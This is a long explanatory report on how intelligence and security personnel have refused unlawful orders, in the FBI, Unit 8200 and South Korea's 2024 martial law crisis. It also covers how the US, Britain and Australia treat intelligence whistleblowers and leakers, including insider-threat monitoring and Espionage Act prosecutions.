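Two years earlier, the FBI had refused to take part in harsh CIA interrogations, but its refusal did not stop them. In the spring of 2002, FBI agents Ali Soufan and Steve Gaudin were questioning Abu Zubaydah, a wounded prisoner whom the CIA held secretly in Thailand. A CIA team that included a contract psychologist took over and began keeping him naked and depriving him of sleep. Soufan protested to headquarters that this was close to torture. The official in charge of counterterrorism told the agents to leave, and Mueller decided that the bureau would take no part in such interrogations. Gaudin stayed a few weeks longer and had fewer moral objections, according to a 2008 review by the Justice Department's inspector general.

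The CIA continued without the FBI agents, and its contractors waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that August, according to the agency's inspector general. The FBI's withdrawal protected its agents, and perhaps some later prosecutions, but it also meant that the people most likely to object were no longer present. Soufan did not testify to Congress until 2009.

### Unit 8200

In September 2014, 43 reservists and former members of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence corps, told the prime minister and the army's chiefs in a published letter that they would no longer take part in the unit's work against Palestinians. They said that the unit collected intimate details, such as health, debts and sexual orientation, about people who had nothing to do with violence, and that other services used this information to press them into becoming informers.

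The army replied that the 43 signatories had not taken such complaints to their commanders. More than 200 other members of the unit signed a letter condemning them, and the army dismissed the refusers from reserve duty a few months later. No one has shown that the refusal changed the unit's intelligence collection. The refusers were a small part of a unit of several thousand, and reservists are away from their desks for most of the year.

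An earlier refusal in the same unit stopped an attack. *Rise and Kill First* (2018), the journalist Ronen Bergman's history of Israel's targeted killings, describes a lieutenant on duty in January 2003, after a double suicide bombing in Tel Aviv. His task was to report when people were inside a Palestinian political office in Gaza, so that the air force could bomb it while it was occupied. Despite his low rank, the strike depended on his information. He concluded that the order was to kill whoever happened to be there, and he withheld the report. The army called off the strike and removed him from his post.

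### South Korea, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to surround the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them and voted the decree down within hours. Yoon lost office the following April and has received a life sentence for rebellion, which he has appealed, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*.

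At about 10:53 that night Yoon telephoned Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service (NIS). According to Herald Business' *Special prosecutor moves to indict ex-NIS deputy chief Hong Jang-won*, Hong says Yoon told him to "round them all up" and to support the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's counter-spy agency. Yoon had not said whom to arrest, so Hong called the command's chief, Yeo In-hyung, who read him a list of politicians that included Lee Jae-myung, then opposition leader and now president. Yoon denies giving such an order. He told the Constitutional Court that he had called to encourage Hong and had asked for help catching spies, according to KBS World's *مسؤول سابق في وكالة المخابرات يشهد ضد الرئيس يون في محاكمة العزل*.

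Hong never said no to Yoon. By his own account, he asked his director, Cho Tae-yong, for instructions and did not help with the arrests. His lawyers say that at 11:57 Yoon or the martial law command gave orders directly to another NIS official, Kim Nam-woo, who had worked under Yoon as a prosecutor. If they are right, the search for a substitute had begun within about an hour of the first call.

The courts have backed Hong on the central fact. Cho had claimed publicly that there was no arrest order, but on 19 August 2026 the Seoul High Court found that Hong had reported one to him on the night in question. It sentenced Cho to two and a half years in prison for his false statements (Latif, 2026, *South Korean court raises ex-spy chief's sentence*). On 18 November the Supreme Court upheld both the sentence and Cho's acquittal on the charge of failing to tell the National Assembly promptly (The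 Korea Times, 2026, *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief*). The appeal judges had found it difficult to say that he was obliged to do so.

Hours after the High Court accepted Hong's account, a special prosecutor indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. The prosecutor alleges that he called his department heads together after the declaration, set up contacts with the counterintelligence command and the police, and ordered staff to the police situation room. The evidence includes an NIS employee's diary. Hong says he only passed on Cho's instruction to compile manuals, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내부고발’ 홍장원, ‘회군 지시’ 조성현 재판행*. An earlier special prosecutor had looked at the same events, cleared Hong and used him as a witness.

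According to OhmyNews' *홍장원 무리한 기소?*, the case may depend on whether Hong reported to Cho to ask for orders so that he could carry out the plan, or was beginning to break away from it. The two would have looked much the same to a colleague. Kim Hee-ri (2026), in *홍장원·조성현 재판 추석 직후 본격화*, reports that the court set a first preparatory hearing for 30 September and that some lawyers think it may dismiss the charge because the second prosecutor found no new evidence. The findings in Cho's case establish what Hong heard and reported, but not what else he did that night.

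The Defense Counterintelligence Command both obeyed and refused orders. Before the declaration, Yeo had written a memo on arresting 14 people and seizing the election commission's servers, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to 18 years, according to Choi Ki-chul (2026) in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*. One of his brigadier generals, Kim Dae-woo, sent 49 investigators to the National Assembly with orders to arrest Lee and another party leader first. He received a five-year sentence, according to Kim Hee-ri (2026) in *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형*.

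The order to take the servers was not carried out. Yeo denied telling anyone to remove or copy them, and the court convicted him of perjury for that denial. Jeong Seong-woo, the officer who says he received the order, testified that he consulted the command's military lawyers and that all seven objected. He then told the teams not to enter the commission's buildings, and several of the teams spent the night at roadside stops and convenience stores. They were in effect disobeying the order, though anyone who phoned would have been told that they were on their way.

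### When refusal worked

Almost everyone in these cases could be replaced individually. The White House had someone else sign within a day of Comey's refusal, and the CIA already had its contractors. Comey's position became strong when others joined him, because Bush could not replace the leaders of the Justice Department and the head of the FBI eight months before an election without the public asking why. They never had to threaten to go to the press, because their departures would have been public anyway. The Israeli reservists refused publicly and as a group, but their unit could do without them.

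Low-ranking people could disrupt an operation when time was short. The lieutenant's silence mattered because the air force wanted the answer that night. The Korean teams needed to stall for only about two and a half hours, until the National Assembly voted. Without the vote, their commanders would have had time to find more willing men. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concludes that the Korean refusals probably prevented something worse, and warns that AI systems which replace such people might comply. The judges who sentenced Yeo partly support the first point. They attributed the lack of direct force at the scene to the half-hearted conduct of field commanders and soldiers, but also to citizens who stood in the way.

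Obeying slowly is safer at the time than refusing openly, but it is harder to prove later. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the army command that guards Seoul, received a medal for stopping reinforcements short of the National Assembly. He is now on trial in the same set of prosecutions as Hong's colleagues, because at 1:04 a.m. he told an officer that the people inside must be dragged out. He told the officer to wait about a quarter of an hour later, and prosecutors say he changed his mind after the vote. An officer who had refused aloud at the start would have a better defence, though he might have lost his command to someone who obeyed.

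Far more people complied than refused. The mail openers relied on postal staff, translators and supervisors for decades, and Stellar Wind's records show that people signed for two years before anyone refused. In Korea, the army's chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, pleaded that he had followed orders. Park Min-kyung reports in *'계엄 가담' 軍지휘관들 중형 선고* that the court replied that he knew there was no emergency and had never asked anyone to reconsider. Another court condemned the officer who led special forces into the parliament building for ignoring subordinates who had questioned whether the mission was lawful.

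That second court acquitted two officers. One ran the defence ministry's investigators, and Yeo's command had asked him for men. The judges did not think he had realised that the men would be used to arrest politicians, so in their view he did not know the request was unlawful or that he had reason to refuse it.

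## What happens to an American insider who reports or leaks?

An American intelligence employee can legally report abuse through official channels and has some protection against reprisal. But her agency controls her security clearance, and courts almost never question a decision to revoke it. If she gives secrets to a journalist instead, she can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, and she can't argue in her defense that the public needed to know. In both cases, the agency has probably recorded much of what she did at her desk beforehand.

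### The route to Congress

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees who report wrongdoing, but not those in the intelligence agencies. Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act in 1998 to fill this gap, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains. The 1998 act created a procedure for employees and contractors to take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress, but it did not ban reprisals.

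An urgent concern is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of the law in running an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity also counts, as does punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern, but a disagreement about policy does not. In the Brussels example, the woman who reads the consultant's mail would have an urgent concern if she could show what the order was for, because Congress has forbidden that kind of targeting.

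An insider must take her complaint to an inspector general before she can give Congress the details. She can go to her own agency's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all 18 agencies. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, according to ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

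A complaint can also be urgent without appearing credible. The employee may then approach the committees herself, but she has to ask the Director how to do so securely and follow the instructions. The law sets no deadline for the Director to give them. A flow chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows that the process ends if the inspector general decides the matter isn't urgent. The inspector general can still look into the allegation under other powers, but the employee can no longer use this process to reach the committees.

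### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained to Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, about a phone call in which President Trump had asked President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog* recounts that the employee also raised concerns about how officials had handled the records of the call and about the role of Trump's personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani. The employee was passing on what several other officials had said and had not heard the call.

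Atkinson found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the fourteenth day. Maguire did not forward it within the seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had supplied the secret opinion behind Stellar Wind. The office's lawyers advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern. At the time, the definition covered only intelligence activities under the Director's authority, and the lawyers did not think it included a president's conversation with a foreign leader.

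Atkinson disagreed but could not overrule them. On 9 September he told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. The press soon learned roughly what it was about, and the House opened an impeachment inquiry. On 25 September the White House released its own record of the call, which confirmed that Trump had asked about Biden. It also let members of Congress read the complaint. The House impeached Trump that December and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. It took an inspector general willing to reveal the complaint's existence, and two weeks of publicity, to get the complaint to Congress.

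Trump fired Atkinson that April. His allies had already publicised a name they believed was the whistleblower's. In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, referred both the whistleblower and Atkinson to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, her office argued that Atkinson had relied on second-hand information and biased witnesses. That would be a fair reason for caution about an uncorroborated complaint, but the White House's record had corroborated the main claim. CBS News reported that the documents Gabbard released contained no direct evidence of a crime. Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas (2026) reported in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment* that such referrals are rare and that transparency advocates have long warned they could frighten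 off later whistleblowers.

After the dispute, members of Congress questioned whether an inspector general's decision was final and whether the law protected a whistleblower's identity well enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2021). Congress's intelligence act for fiscal 2022 gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is an urgent concern, according to the Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. Congress has also dropped the wording about the Director's authority. A Director could no longer do quite what Maguire did. However, if an inspector general wrongly decides that a complaint isn't urgent, that decision is now final, and the president can fire inspectors general.

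### Who protects the person who complains

For fourteen years after the 1998 act, intelligence employees had a procedure for complaining but no specific protection if they used it. President Obama added some protection in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress wrote it into law in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018). Contractors did not get fuller protection until January 2018, more than four years after Snowden cited his lack of it as a reason for going to the press. Agencies may no longer fire or demote employees or contractors, or revoke their clearances, for making a lawful disclosure.

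The weak point in an intelligence whistleblower's protection is enforcement. Most other federal employees can appeal to an independent board and then to a court. An intelligence employee must first complain inside her own agency. She can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review only after exhausting that agency's process, according to ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures*. The inspector general decides whether to convene a panel of three inspectors general, which can only make recommendations to the head of the agency she accuses. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* also criticizes the law for offering no explicit remedy when someone exposes a whistleblower's name.

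Few people get as far as an external review panel. In the six months to March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community closed three requests for external review and was still evaluating 28. It also finished six reprisal investigations of its own and partly upheld one complaint. That employee said that the agency had twice denied them a promotion and had not paid them for some work. The only remedy was one recommendation to a manager. Some of the rejected complaints may have been baseless, but the summaries are too short to tell. Four of the six case numbers date from 2023, which suggests that employees can wait about two years or more for an answer while working for the people they have accused.

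Control over security clearances gives an agency even more power. Nearly every job in intelligence requires a clearance, so an agency can end a career by suspending one, without dismissing anyone. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have mostly declined to review such decisions since. An agency may not withdraw a clearance as a reprisal, but it can defend itself by showing that it would have withdrawn the clearance anyway, and it holds most of the evidence about its own reasons.

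Lawyers also need clearances to read their clients' classified papers. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented the Ukraine whistleblower. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December. By then Zaid was representing another employee, whose complaint was about Gabbard.

### The complaint about the Director

The employee alleged that somebody had restricted a highly classified report and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, both for political reasons. Newspapers traced the complaint to an NSA intercept in which two foreigners discussed Iran and someone close to Trump. The newspapers said the complaint accused Gabbard of stopping the NSA from circulating the intercept. The Associated Press reported their account in *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) but could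 not confirm it. Gabbard denied any wrongdoing.

In mid-April 2025 the employee submitted a single page to the inspector general's office. It left out the most secret details because the employee did not know who in the office would read it, according to the employee's lawyers in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). On 9 May Gabbard placed one of her advisers in that office, and he continued to report to her. Her press secretary said that the adviser had found evidence of politicisation there.

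On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided the allegations would be urgent if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, with new evidence, she found the first allegation did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the second. The lawyers say the employee learned of the later finding only in February 2026.

Neither finding removed the employee's right to approach the committees. The employee asked for security instructions on 6 June, and only Gabbard, the subject of the complaint, could give them. The inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that Gabbard's general counsel told Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October, that the complaint's classification was complicated, and that Gabbard told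 him in December she had not known instructions were outstanding. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* also lists a government shutdown and staff turnover among the reasons for the delay.

Gabbard gave her approval on 30 January 2026. In early February, as the Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence, Fox hand-carried it to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees. They could read it but not keep it. When they asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Her general counsel warned the employee's lawyer that he or his client could face criminal charges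 if they revealed classified material while briefing lawmakers. On 24 February the employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees.

The complaint may well have been wrong. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House committee, read it and agreed that it was not credible. Fox, whom CBS News describes as a former Gabbard aide, said the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, which would explain some of the delay. None of this justifies an eight-month delay, because Congress created the direct route precisely for employees whom the inspector general doesn't believe. The general counsel argued that the law sets no time limit for the instructions, and Whistleblower Aid conceded that he might be technically correct. Fox also wrote that he would probably have ruled a similar complaint not urgent, in which case it would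 not have had to go to Congress.

Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Jay Clayton, who became Director in August after Bill Pulte's short interim, has been undoing much of what Gabbard and Pulte did, according to Palmer (2026) in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. But two former officials and a serving one said in The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House because they fear retaliation.

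### Inspectors general since 2025

*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general and that in 2025 his administration withheld money from the council that coordinates their work. The first group, fired in January 2025, included the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office also oversees military intelligence. That September, a judge ruled that the president had broken the law by firing them without proper notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared the administration's treatment of inspectors general would discourage whistleblowers.

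Complaints have increased, however. Fox's office opened 318 between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 116 in the same months three years earlier. Of the 318, 101 came from members of the public and 111 from the Director's own office, which had been through deep cuts, so the increase does not show that intelligence staff feel safer. Only 17 came from the NSA and 14 from the CIA, but both agencies have their own inspectors general, and the figures do not include every complaint those offices received.

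Seven of the submissions were filed as urgent concerns, and none had reached Congress by the end of March. Fox ruled three of them not urgent. Two complainants were not eligible to use the procedure, one withdrew, and one case was still open.

One of the three he rejected resembles the Brussels order. It alleged that an intelligence employee, who had since left, had told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans. Fox noted that no collection took place, that witnesses contradicted the complainant, and that the agency had no record of the instruction. These are sensible reasons to doubt an allegation, but the best time to report an improper order is before anyone carries it out, and someone who does so will seldom have better evidence. In another case Fox objected that the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the officials' intentions, though the Ukraine whistleblower had little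 such knowledge either.

Fox's office has trouble checking such things on its own. The law gives it direct access to any information it needs, but it has no technical means of searching most agencies' systems. It often has to ask the people in charge of those systems, who, the office points out, may be the subjects of the inquiry. The office is also the central registry for leak investigations, and agencies must notify it within seven working days of opening one. An employee might reasonably wonder whether to confide in an office that also keeps track of leak investigations.

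### The Espionage Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War, and prosecutors now use it against spies and people who talk to the press. Its main provision forbids willfully passing "information relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it. If the charge concerns information rather than documents, prosecutors must also show that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. A companion provision covers classified information about intercepted communications, so it is especially suited to NSA cases.

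Motive is not part of the offence. A defendant who wanted to expose a crime has acted just as willfully as one who wanted money, so judges generally keep evidence of good intentions from the jury. At the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, his lawyer asked him why he had copied it. The prosecution objected, and the judge did not let Ellsberg answer. (The judge later dismissed the case, partly because of a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.) If a defendant is convicted, the judge can consider motive in deciding the sentence.

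This has some justification. An employee sees only her own compartment and can easily misjudge the harm a disclosure would do, as Snowden's critics say he did. Almost any leaker could also claim a noble motive, and the government might have to reveal more secrets to prove the damage. But as a result, the law treats a person who proves that the government broke the law exactly like one who does not, at least until sentencing.

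Thomas Drake, the NSA executive who had complained about Stellar Wind, faced up to 35 years in prison on ten counts, five of them for keeping defence documents. Prosecutors dropped the ten counts days before his trial in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, misusing an NSA computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and criticised the government for leaving the case unresolved for so long. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

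John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, confirmed on television in 2007 that the agency had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, but he went to prison for a different disclosure. In 2012 he admitted giving a reporter the name of a covert colleague. Prosecutors dropped their Espionage Act charges, and he received a 30-month sentence. His supporters point out that nobody went to prison for the waterboarding, though disclosing the name did not expose any abuse.

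Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010. They included a video of an American helicopter crew killing civilians in Baghdad, but also far more diplomatic cables than she could have read. A military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy and sentenced her to 35 years for other offences, several under the Espionage Act. Obama commuted the sentence in 2017, and she left prison after seven years in custody.

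Reality Winner and Daniel Hale disclosed far less. Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a single report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems to The Intercept, a news site, and was sentenced to 63 months in prison in 2018. Hale, who had worked on drone operations in the Air Force, leaked documents about them that he took from a later contracting job. The documents showed that during one five-month period of a campaign in Afghanistan, nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. He was sentenced to 45 months in 2021.

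Senior officials who leak tend to get lighter punishment. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, lent his biographer notebooks full of highly classified material, though not to expose any abuse, and lied to the FBI about it. He got probation in 2015.

### How agencies watch their staff

Manning's disclosures also changed how agencies monitor their employees. In October 2011 Obama issued Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency with classified networks to run an insider-threat programme for detecting spying, leaks and sabotage by its own staff. Later standards require agencies to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, read emails and chats, and keep copies of the files staff handle. Software compares this activity with set rules or with a person's usual behaviour, and alerts an investigator when, say, someone prints documents unrelated to her job.

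Winner's case shows how well the records identify a leaker. When The Intercept asked the government about the leaked report, investigators checked who had printed it. Six people had, and only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the story appeared. Snowden had been luckier four years earlier because his site in Hawaii had not yet installed the latest monitoring software.

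Agencies also check on people with clearances outside the office. They used to reinvestigate them every five or ten years. Now, under continuous vetting, automated checks of criminal, financial and travel records run all the time. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people.

The CIA and NSA also rely on polygraphs, which measure signs of stress such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. In 2003, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. Even with a generous assumption about accuracy, a polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people. If examiners set it to fail only 39 innocent people, eight spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling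 secrets to Moscow.

Polygraphs can still frighten people, and leaders have used them for more than catching spies. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel.

That same month the Washington Post reported that a team under Gabbard wanted the emails and chat logs of the largest spy agencies, to search them with AI for signs of efforts to undermine Trump's agenda. Older software could count downloads or search for a word, but a language model can read millions of messages for attitude, which used to take a very large number of human readers. It is unclear how much the team obtained before Gabbard disbanded it. In May 2026 her office said the inspector general knew of allegations that the CIA had spied on her investigators, and the CIA said it would support any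 investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Straight to the Point*.

### Spies, leakers and lawful complaints

Agencies have good reason to watch their staff. Ames betrayed Soviet citizens who were working for the CIA, and Moscow executed at least ten of them. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's own case files to see whether anyone suspected him. An alert on those searches could have ended his spying years sooner. Jack Teixeira, a young airman, posted secret reports about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

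Monitoring might not have stopped Teixeira, though. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and had warned him, but the Air Force's inspector general found that several of them failed to report everything they knew. Someone who knows how the monitoring works can also avoid it. In 2025 prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a technician in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider-threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a friendly foreign government. They said he had copied the material by hand and hidden the notes in his socks.

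The 2011 order forbids insider-threat programmes to deter or detect disclosures that the whistleblower laws protect, but software that collects everybody's email also collects whistleblowers' email. In 2014 the intelligence community's inspector general, Charles McCullough, told Congress in letters that CIA security staff had come across emails between congressional staff and the officials who handled whistleblower cases during routine monitoring. Many of the emails concerned complaints that were still open, and McCullough warned of a chilling effect. The public learned of this only in 2018, when Senator Chuck Grassley released the letters after a long effort to have them declassified. Managers at the Food and Drug Administration went further. They monitored the computers of scientists who had complained about unsafe medical devices and captured their messages to members of Congress.

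These cases show that monitoring can reach protected complaints, but not how many people it has deterred from complaining. Nobody seems to have published a measurement from inside the intelligence agencies, and the rising number of complaints to Fox's office is only weak evidence that the effect is small. An employee can complain without using her computer, since his office accepts letters and visits and has drop boxes in some buildings. Gathering proof unseen is harder, because she has to search for documents, open them and perhaps print them, which leaves a log much like that of someone preparing a leak. Fox's office plans to review whether agencies' insider-threat policies meet the standards and work effectively, but its published aims do not mention the effect on people who report abuse.

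## How do allied countries treat intelligence whistleblowers?

Britain, Australia, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands each have a watchdog outside the agencies that can hear an intelligence employee's report of wrongdoing. They differ more in how they treat someone who tells the public. Britain and Australia do not let intelligence staff argue in court that the public needed to know. Canada allows this defence, but under conditions so strict that nobody is known to have met them. In much of Europe, a convicted insider can also take their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2013 that Romania had violated an officer's right to free expression after he exposed phone tapping.

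### Britain and the Shayler case

Section 1 of Britain's *Official Secrets Act 1989* makes it a crime for a serving or former member of the intelligence services to disclose anything about security or intelligence without lawful authority. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure did harm. For other civil servants and contractors, they normally have to show actual or likely damage, but a minister can place such a person under the stricter rule by written notice. The offence also covers false information that an insider presents as a genuine secret.

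An official has lawful authority to disclose information only when doing so is part of her official duty, so she can tell a colleague whose job is to hear complaints, but not a newspaper. She has a defence if she did not know the information concerned security or intelligence, or if she reasonably believed she had authority, but neither defence helps someone who knowingly exposed a crime.

In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official who had sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. Ponting had argued that the disclosure was in the interest of the state, and the judge had all but told the jury to convict him. Parliament dropped the wording that Ponting had relied on when it passed the Official Secrets Act 1989.

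David Shayler tested the new law. He worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1991 to 1996, and later gave documents to The Mail on Sunday, which published its articles in August 1997. According to the House of Lords judgment in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the newspaper later returned 29 documents, some of them top secret, and prosecutors alleged that it had paid him a substantial sum. Shayler left the country just before publication. An attempt to extradite him from France failed, but he returned voluntarily in August 2000, saying he wanted a jury to judge him.

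Before the trial of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, the judge ruled that he could not argue to the jury that his disclosures were necessary in the public interest, even to prevent deaths. In March 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that the Official Secrets Act contained no such defence. It held that this was compatible with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression.

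The Irish Times' *House of Lords rules against Shayler in MI5 case* reported that Lord Bingham, the senior judge, stressed the special duties of people who work in the security services. He also reasoned that the ban was not total, because a former officer could take his concerns to the police, the attorney general or certain other officials, and could ask for permission to publish. If the service refused, he could ask a court to review the refusal. This is a reasonable answer to someone who tried none of those routes, but it is less convincing for an officer who believes that the service's own leaders approved the abuse, because she would have to ask them for permission to expose it.

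A jury convicted Shayler that November, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. *Drop shield of secrecy* (2002), in the journalists' trade paper Press Gazette, complained that the jurors had not been allowed to consider whether he knew of something serious enough to justify breaking the rules, but conceded that he might be a fantasist who wanted money. His gravest claim was that British intelligence had backed a plot to kill the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, which the foreign secretary dismissed as fantasy. The trial did not settle whether the claim was true, because under the act its truth had no bearing on his guilt.

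### Katharine Gun and the email from the NSA

The Shayler rulings left former officers a narrow chance to plead necessity, a defence that excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent imminent death or serious injury. The trial judge had said that no former officer could use it. The Court of Appeal disagreed in principle but found nothing in the facts to support the defence in Shayler's case.

Katharine Gun was a Mandarin translator at GCHQ. On 31 January 2003 an NSA official sent an email asking for help in spying on several countries' delegations to the UN Security Council, whose votes could decide whether the Council backed an invasion of Iraq. Gun was one of the staff who received it. She printed it and passed it to a friend with contacts in the press, and The Observer published it on 2 March. She confessed to her manager a few days later, and prosecutors charged her that November. Her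 lawyers planned to argue that she had tried to save lives by preventing an illegal war.

When the case came to court on 25 February 2004, Gun pleaded not guilty and the prosecution offered no evidence. Prosecutors said they no longer had a realistic prospect of convicting her, and refused to explain further. Her lawyers had just demanded the government's legal advice on the war, and her supporters concluded that ministers wanted to keep it out of court. The government denied any political motive. Whatever the reason, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, was in an awkward position, because the act required his consent to a prosecution and he had also written the advice.

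Gun went free, but her case set no precedent. Another GCHQ translator in her position would have to risk a trial to find out whether a court would accept necessity as a defence.

### The British route to a judge

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave British insiders a clearer alternative. It created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees how public bodies use interception and other surveillance powers. Under section 237, an insider who gives the commissioner information for the purposes of his work does not breach a duty of confidence or any other legal restriction on disclosure. She does not need someone to find her complaint urgent or credible first, as an American inspector general does, and she does not have to ask the head of her agency for instructions.

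The route covers only the commissioner's functions, so it suits a complaint about an unlawful interception better than one about the purpose of a war, which was Gun's concern. The commissioner also leads the judges who approve many of the most intrusive warrants, so an employee who thinks one of them misunderstood an operation has to ask the same office to reconsider it. That may still work well when an agency has misled the judge, as the head of the office in the Brussels example would have done, because the judge has good reason to resent it.

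In *Protection of official data* (2020), the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, thought Britain's existing routes for whistleblowers might not satisfy Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights in every case. An official could approach the police, Parliament's intelligence committee or internal channels, among other bodies, and the Commission asked how many of them she should have to try in an emergency before anyone investigates. It recommended a new independent commissioner who could receive complaints of serious wrongdoing, act quickly and compel people to cooperate.

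It also recommended a public interest defence. The defendant would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was in the public interest both for the recipient to know the information and for her to disclose it the way she did. The second condition deals with the strongest complaint about Edward Snowden, because someone who released one revealing document along with thousands of irrelevant ones could fail it even if a court thought releasing the single document was justified.

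Other parts of the Law Commission's package were less generous to leakers. The package would have removed the need to prove damage in cases against ordinary civil servants and contractors, partly because proving it can force prosecutors to reveal more secrets in open court. Prosecutors would instead have had to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, such as that she knew the disclosure would cause harm. The Commission also thought Parliament should consider raising the two-year maximum sentence because one person can now release terabytes of data at once.

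Parliament used the National Security Act 2023 to adopt many of the proposals on espionage, but not the new commissioner or the public interest defence. Section 1 of the 1989 act still contained no such defence in April 2026. There is fewer than one prosecution a year under the 1989 act, according to the House of Commons Library's *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*. This could be because prosecutors are restrained, few insiders dare to leak, or the government would rather not reveal secrets in court. Gun's case makes the last explanation plausible for at least some leaks.

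### Australia: Witness K, Bernard Collaery and David McBride

Australia has an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who is independent of the agencies and can demand their records. The best-known Australian case began when "Witness K" went to the Inspector-General. Witness K, whose name the courts have kept secret, was an officer of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS), which spies abroad. He alleged that in 2004 ASIS had bugged the offices of Timor-Leste's cabinet while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas under the sea between them. The Australian government has never officially confirmed the operation.

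After Witness K complained to the Inspector-General, he received permission to consult Bernard Collaery, a lawyer with a security clearance. In 2013 Timor-Leste challenged the resulting treaty before an arbitration tribunal in The Hague, and Witness K was due to give evidence. That December, Australian security officers raided his home and Collaery's office, and the government took Witness K's passport.

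Prosecutors charged both men in 2018 with conspiring to reveal secret information about ASIS. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended three-month sentence in 2021. Collaery fought the charges for four years, much of that time arguing over how secret his trial should be. A new attorney general, Mark Dreyfus, ended the prosecution in July 2022.

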